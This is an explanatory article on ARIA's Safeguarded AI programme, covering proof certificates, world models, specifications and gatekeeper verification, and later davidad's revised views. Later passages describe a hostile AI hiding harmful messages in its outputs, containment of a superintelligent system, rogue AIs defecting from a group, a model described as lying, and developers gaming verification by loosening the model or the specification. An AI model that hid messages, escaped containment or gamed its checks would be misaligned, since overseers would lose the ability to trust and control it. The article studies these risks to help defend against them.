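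Unlike the proofs in the table, trials in the real world can provide evidence that the world model is wrong. In the battery example, surges were more common than the model allowed, and the true risk of an outage was 0.144% per day instead of at most 0.072%. A trial of 1,000 days would pass without an outage about 24% of the time (0.99856¹⁰⁰⁰), and the town would learn little. One outage would not settle the matter either, because the faulty model also gives up to a 51% chance of one or more in 1,000 days. Three or more would be real evidence against the model, which puts the chance of that below 4%. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the error, because the proof takes the surge rate as given.

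### Searching for a proof and checking it

A proof can be very hard to find and easy to check. A person may need a while to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and it does not matter who found the factors or how. The two factors serve as a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. Dalrymple wanted to use powerful black-box AI systems in this way. An untrusted system would search for a proof and output a proof certificate. A program simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand would then check the certificate.

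A certificate can also bound a probability. In this made-up example, an AI system runs a fund that starts with £10 million. Each month the fund gains £1 million with probability 2/3 or loses £1 million with probability 1/3, and it fails if it reaches zero. The certificate is a function, h(k) = 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the fund's current size in millions. The expected value of h one month later is:

⅓ × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + ⅔ × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵏ

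So h does not rise on average. It is never negative, it starts at 2⁻¹⁰, and it equals 1 if the fund fails. A standard theorem then implies that the fund fails with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, however long it runs. Anyone can check h with a few lines of algebra, though finding it may take ingenuity.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker for formal proofs can be a few hundred lines long. People then have to understand the checker but don't have to read the proof or the AI system, which is why Level 9 is enough. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about language models in *Prediction*. Language models often invent things, but the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

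But the certificate covers only what the theorem states. According to the blog kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a tester used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack the result. In 105 million runs, the application's own code had no memory errors. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that a compiled Lean program needs.

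### How cheap proof has become

The usual example of how much work formal verification used to take is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude worked from the compiled programs and proved that 123 open-source libraries have certain security properties. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

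The libraries came from a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. Claude turned such tests into theorems about every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, from each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The theorems hold in a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor.

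This is a narrow Level 3 specification. An image library that decoded every photograph as a black square would satisfy it. The seL4 proof established much more, that the kernel does what its designers specified, so the two costs are not directly comparable. Still, nobody could have afforded 123 such projects at close to the old price.

The model of the processor is also getting closer to the machines people use. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most personal computers. The instructions of x86 are harder to model than those of RISC-V.

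Mathematics shows how far the method can go when the specification is short and undisputed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

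Every checker would also have accepted a valid proof of a slightly different statement, so the communities did not rely on the checkers alone. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

### What this does for physical systems

Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires no world model. For a software library, most of the world model describes the processor, whose rules engineers wrote down when they designed it. No comparable set of rules exists for a power grid, which is affected by people and weather, and making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone write one.

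Proofs do help with the software inside physical machines. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA's second thesis for the programme, cites an American military research project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. The proofs protected the helicopter from hackers but did not cover whether it would fly safely in a storm. They also assume that the chips work as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

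Proving that a neural network will keep a power grid stable is a different kind of task from checking a library. Ammann warns that a direct proof may be intractable, but hopes for neural certificates, in which a second network does the job of h in the fund example and a small trusted checker confirms that it has the required properties. Of davidad's four hypotheses from 2022, the results of 2026 mainly support the model-checking hypothesis, which says that a verifier could find tight enough bounds soon enough to matter. Even that support is indirect, because none of these proofs is about a trained network acting on the physical world.

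### Saying what people want

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research calls the distance between what people mean and what a program precisely does the "intent gap". This gap has always existed in software engineering, but it matters far more now that AI systems write so much code. Lahiri argues that the main problem has become a lack of specifications to verify against, rather than verification itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a verification company, likewise think that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

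A checker can reject a bad proof automatically, but no program can confirm that a specification matches what a person intended, because the intent exists only in that person's head. The best available method is to ask that person good questions. Lahiri reports early evidence that language models can draft useful specifications, and that developers catch more bugs when they work out the formal version interactively. For the battery, an interactive tool might show the drafters a week in which one district loses power for four minutes every evening and ask whether that should count as an outage. They would probably say yes, which would close the loophole.

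This works when the people answering can judge the case. It is less promising for specifying harm from new molecules, where the drafters may not recognise a dangerous example.

### How the parts depend on each other

Suppose the modellers of the town's grid first treat the town as a single unit that either has power or does not. They then improve the model by splitting the town into ten districts. "Outage" could now mean a failure in any district or only a failure in all of them, so the drafters have to rewrite the specification. They may also want to add requirements they could not express before, such as stricter protection for the district with the hospital.

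The better model also makes the proof harder. If each district has one unit that is either on or off, ten districts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Verifiers can avoid checking every combination, for example by proving things about one district at a time. But this requires a specification for each part as well as for the whole, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that some AI components have none. They suggest inferring the missing specifications automatically.

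The verifier's results can also lead developers to change the world model and the specification. When a proof fails, the developers can improve the controller, but they can also pass verification by narrowing the surge range in the model or loosening the definition of an outage, neither of which makes the town safer. The people who approve such changes should therefore not be the ones who need the certificate.

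Any change to the model, the specification or the controller makes the old certificate out of date. At seL4's cost, few developers could have afforded to keep a proof current while scientists revised the model. If AI systems write the proofs, developers may be able to redo them in full after each revision. Someone still has to check each time that the specification defines "outage" as the residents understand it, because the proof may succeed even with the wrong definition.

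## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme used the division

ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to build a world model, a specification and a verifier together, and to use them on a working system in industry. Dalrymple published the plan in February 2024. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work and the main round of physical applications, and now concentrates on tools for formal verification and on computer security.

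### The gatekeeper workflow

At the centre of the plan was what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper, a workflow in which developers may deploy an AI system only after a checker has accepted its proof certificate. It starts from an ordinary frontier model, which developers copy several times and adapt to different jobs:

1. Some copies help to write the world model. One talks with scientists, one reads papers and one works from data. Each proposes changes, much as a programmer proposes a change to shared code.
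2. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and proposes changes to the safety specification.
3. People review every proposed change before it enters the shared record of models and specifications.
4. A modified form of reinforcement learning turns another copy into the autonomous system, such as a controller for a power grid. The training rewards being easy to verify as well as doing the task.
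5. A further copy searches for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit, whichever of the plausible starting conditions turns out to be the real one. It records the proof in a certificate.
6. A formally verified program checks the certificate. If it passes, the developers may deploy the controller.

The copies that propose models and specifications would have roughly human ability, since people have to understand their proposals. The proof search and the controller could far exceed human ability.

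If the verifier finds conditions in which the controller fails, the training process can add them to its data and try again. Dalrymple also allowed for checking while the system runs. Before the battery controller from the earlier example acted, a fast verifier would have to prove that a simple backup controller could very probably still keep the supply stable afterwards. If the verifier did not finish the proof in time, the backup would take over, which would be safe because the verifier had proved this one step earlier. The main controller could then be a complete black box. Both kinds of checking still depend on the world model, which the verifier uses to work out what the backup can recover from.

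### Three areas of work

ARIA divided the programme into three areas, each of which had to refute a claim that Dalrymple expected from sceptics.

- Scaffolding had to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Its teams would build a tool with which experts in, say, epidemics or power grids could write models and specifications without being mathematicians. The models had to fit together, so that a lockdown in one would change electricity demand in another.
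- Machine learning had to refute the claim that an AI system trained to meet such a specification provably could not compete economically. Its team would train a controller for an important complex system, in simulation. The controller needed proven limits on its risk, and had to perform better and cope better with bad events than uncertified ones.
- Applications had to refute the claim that nobody would use such systems even if they worked. An organisation would have to run one in production.

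ARIA renumbered the areas in 2026, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in the older documents and applications in the newer ones.

None of the areas corresponds to a single part of the guarantee:

| Area | World model | Specification | Verifier | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Modelling language, version control | Specification language, tools for drawing out what people want | Proof language and checker | Format for describing neural networks |
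| Machine learning | AI help with writing models | AI help with drafting, and a process for agreeing on acceptable risk (later moved to scaffolding) | AI search for proofs | Training of controllers that a verifier can certify |
| Applications | Models of one industry | Requirements from its users | Use of the other areas' tools | A controller in real use |

The three languages depend on one another, so it made sense for one group of theorists to design them all. The split also let ARIA set different rules on secrecy. Scaffolding would be open source, so that rival companies or countries could check each other's certificates. Machine learning would be done in a secure environment because its results would also make AI easier to misuse. ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for all the machine learning work to an organisation with strong governance.

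In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple relaxed the machine-learning team's requirements. The team could use verifiers from Level 7 upwards, including those whose estimates become correct only in the long run, if it combined them with adversarial training. The 2024 paper had argued that strong guarantees need Level 8.

ARIA also chose applications that would make world models easier to build. Scientists had to understand the problem in principle, be able to measure it, and be able to predict it without small differences in starting conditions greatly changing the result. Ideally, the only difficulty would be the number of interacting parts, as in balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain. This was sensible for a demonstration, but success would not have answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds's objection, which concerns biology that nobody understands well enough to model.

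### The bargain the plan depended on

A working gatekeeper was meant to change what governments and companies would agree to. Dalrymple argued that the main players could rationally agree to use powerful AI only with guarantees, provided experts came to believe that such AI could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would.

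An invented game between two countries shows the reasoning. Each country gains 4 if both race to build unconstrained AI, 10 if both hold back, and 2 if it holds back alone. If racing alone brings 12, each gains more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain only 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone brings only 8, each does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to, which is a stag hunt. But if holding back takes so long and earns so little that each country gains only 3 when both do it, they prefer the race even to a perfectly reliable agreement, a case Dalrymple calls deadlock.

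In his simplified model, people in 2024 thought the safe path would take 30 years and earn 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, which meant deadlock. A successful programme would change their estimates to 13 years and 6%, enough to turn the deadlock into a stag hunt. He estimated that the true figures after success would be 10 years and 20%. These figures are forecasts, and the agreement depends on other people believing them.

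Hatfield-Dodds objected that AI systems built with guarantees would not be competitive. Dalrymple's plan did not need them to match ordinary AI, as long as everyone accepted the same restriction. The objection is much stronger if such an agreement is unlikely, because without one, a company earning 6% of what its rivals earn will not last long.

### The cancelled grant

ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant within two months of the 1 October 2025 application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, davidad said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, supported this. He now expected general models to gain many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, and when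 he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding, which it now calls tooling, and widened the programme's aim beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware. davidad also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their models. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of test cases, because the model has to prove that its program is correct for every input.

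Relying on general models has worked for proof search. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models, given only the specification, produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing code with proofs. Anthropic's later project with 123 open-source libraries is much stronger evidence, since those are real software in wide use.

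But besides proof search, the cancelled grant's team would have trained controllers that are easy to verify. Results about ordinary software do not show that general models can produce such controllers.

### Security first

By May 2026 ARIA had also dropped the planned second round of physical applications, which was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA says the plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption proved false. A safer way to access dangerous abilities does little good if people can already get them from openly available AI.

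Nora Ammann, who had become programme director, set out the new thesis. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aimed instead to make society more resilient to AI-enabled harm. The programme focuses first on cybersecurity and may extend to physical systems, such as grids and medical devices, as the tools mature. It ends in late 2027.

In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that finding and patching bugs puts defenders at a disadvantage. AI helps both attackers and defenders find bugs, but defenders also have to install each patch on old systems that cannot easily be shut down. Each patch fixes one bug, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

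Security also suits the method because an attacker who can only send bits through wires has a limited set of ways in. If a specification covers everything the software may do, and a proof shows that the software does nothing else, such an attacker has nothing to exploit. ARIA's call estimates that attacks of this kind account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involve methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers, which a proof about code does not prevent. The world model also gets harder to write closer to the hardware, because manufacturers often describe a processor's instructions only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and two chips may implement the same description differently.

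According to the call, a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions may fail in deployment, so each team works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team then tests it for a week, looking for attacks that the model or the specification left out. Everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

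### What survived the cuts

An advantage of dividing the work this way is that ARIA could drop the machine-learning area without stopping the others. A proof checker checks a certificate the same way whatever its source, so the theorists could keep designing the language and the programmers could keep building the platform whether the proofs came from a British non-profit or from Claude.

However, the cancelled parts were the ones that would have combined the rest. The machine-learning team was to train a controller and prove its safety against a world model, and later application teams were to put such a controller into service. ARIA has not ruled out a combined system. Ammann still describes a possible physical system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, certified as a whole, and she left open whether to hold another applications call in 2027. A team funded then would have less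 than a year before the programme ends.

The cuts also removed the planned test of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, so nobody in the programme now has to show that a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one in a physical industry. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that success in any one of the three areas would make the programme valuable, which is still possible, and that success in all three would show a path to safe transformative AI.

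### What the teams have produced

Most of the work so far is theory, and it supports all three parts. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 were still active in August 2026. Together they are meant to produce a single definition of the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. davidad expected the definition to be hundreds of pages long and to appear in September 2026. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

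The leaders of two of these projects, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on using assume-guarantee reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that never rises as a system runs, and it certifies that the system is stable. Combining these functions would help a verifier check large systems such as grids.

ARIA sought three to six teams of software developers to build the platform and its interface, and set aside £14.2 million for the work, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from 2025. The platform is to be a database that checks proofs as AI agents add to it. An agent can store a theorem only with a valid proof, and adding a fact does not require rechecking the whole database. This would help keep certificates current while scientists revise a model. Programmers had only begun to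 write the code when davidad described the platform in 2026.

Nine teams worked on applications in the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The most concrete results ARIA describes come from a team led by the start-up HASH that studies how medicines reach patients. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses. This work advances the world model and, through the interviews, the safety specification. ARIA does not report a proven bound on any risk or a measured saving from the work.

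ARIA first planned to spend £20 million on cybersecurity and later backed eight projects with £22 million. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones, and the first projects were due to start in September 2026. They mainly test the verifier, on systems whose world model is a description of a computer. ARIA is still taking applications from other teams.

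### Why davidad changed his mind

In April 2026 davidad stepped down as director, though he remains a technical adviser. He explained his reasons in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, which made clear that he had changed his mind much more about politics and AI systems than about the engineering.

He still thinks the engineering can work wherever people can reliably audit the specification. In 2022 he expected it to take five to ten years, and he considers the tools on schedule for the end of 2027. He also believes that engineers could build a container that a superintelligent system could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. The hard part is getting useful work out of the system safely, since a hostile one could hide something harmful in its answer. He would therefore set only problems with one correct answer. A request for a mask design, for example, would specify the mask's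 cost, weight and efficiency, and then add perhaps 50 ranked tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The system would have to prove that no other design is as good by these criteria, which leaves no room for hidden messages.

He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5–12% of GDP, and calls that "way less" than unrestricted AI could offer. The estimate is rough, but in making it he concedes much of Hatfield-Dodds's point about competitiveness.

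He gave up the premise that governments would make everyone use such a method. He cited a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Whether or not the project succeeds, he said, it "completely ruins game theory", because China's leaders have reason to believe it will succeed. He also said that companies and governments do not see the risk as high enough to stop racing. A serious warning incident could change that, but he thinks one is unlikely. He does think a narrower agreement is feasible, in which the United States and China would let only vetted organisations use the most powerful models.

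He has also become more hopeful about AI systems themselves. For years he questioned each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise, by which he means able to judge correctly what is good. He thought the answer was no up to and including OpenAI's o3, which he calls "a pathological liar". He began to change his mind in 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4, though he regards Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as steps backwards.

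He also points to experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to praise Hitler. He infers that good and bad traits are linked inside a model, so training in one virtue should strengthen others, and a badly misaligned model should show signs of it. The experiments support this link for bad traits, but they are weaker evidence that a model that behaves well can be trusted with much more power. davidad said that the empirical evidence mattered less to him than his "non empirical vibes". Ammann is more cautious, and her thesis leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

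davidad now expects both rogue and well-aligned AI systems, and wants the programme's tools to help the aligned ones prove things to each other and cooperate in defence. He gave the example of 20 AI systems working together, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the group on any day. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority do so on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. If one flaw in their training makes them all fail together, it could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about once every three years. He thinks that giving the systems different instructions would probably make them varied enough, and that using models from competing companies would help further.
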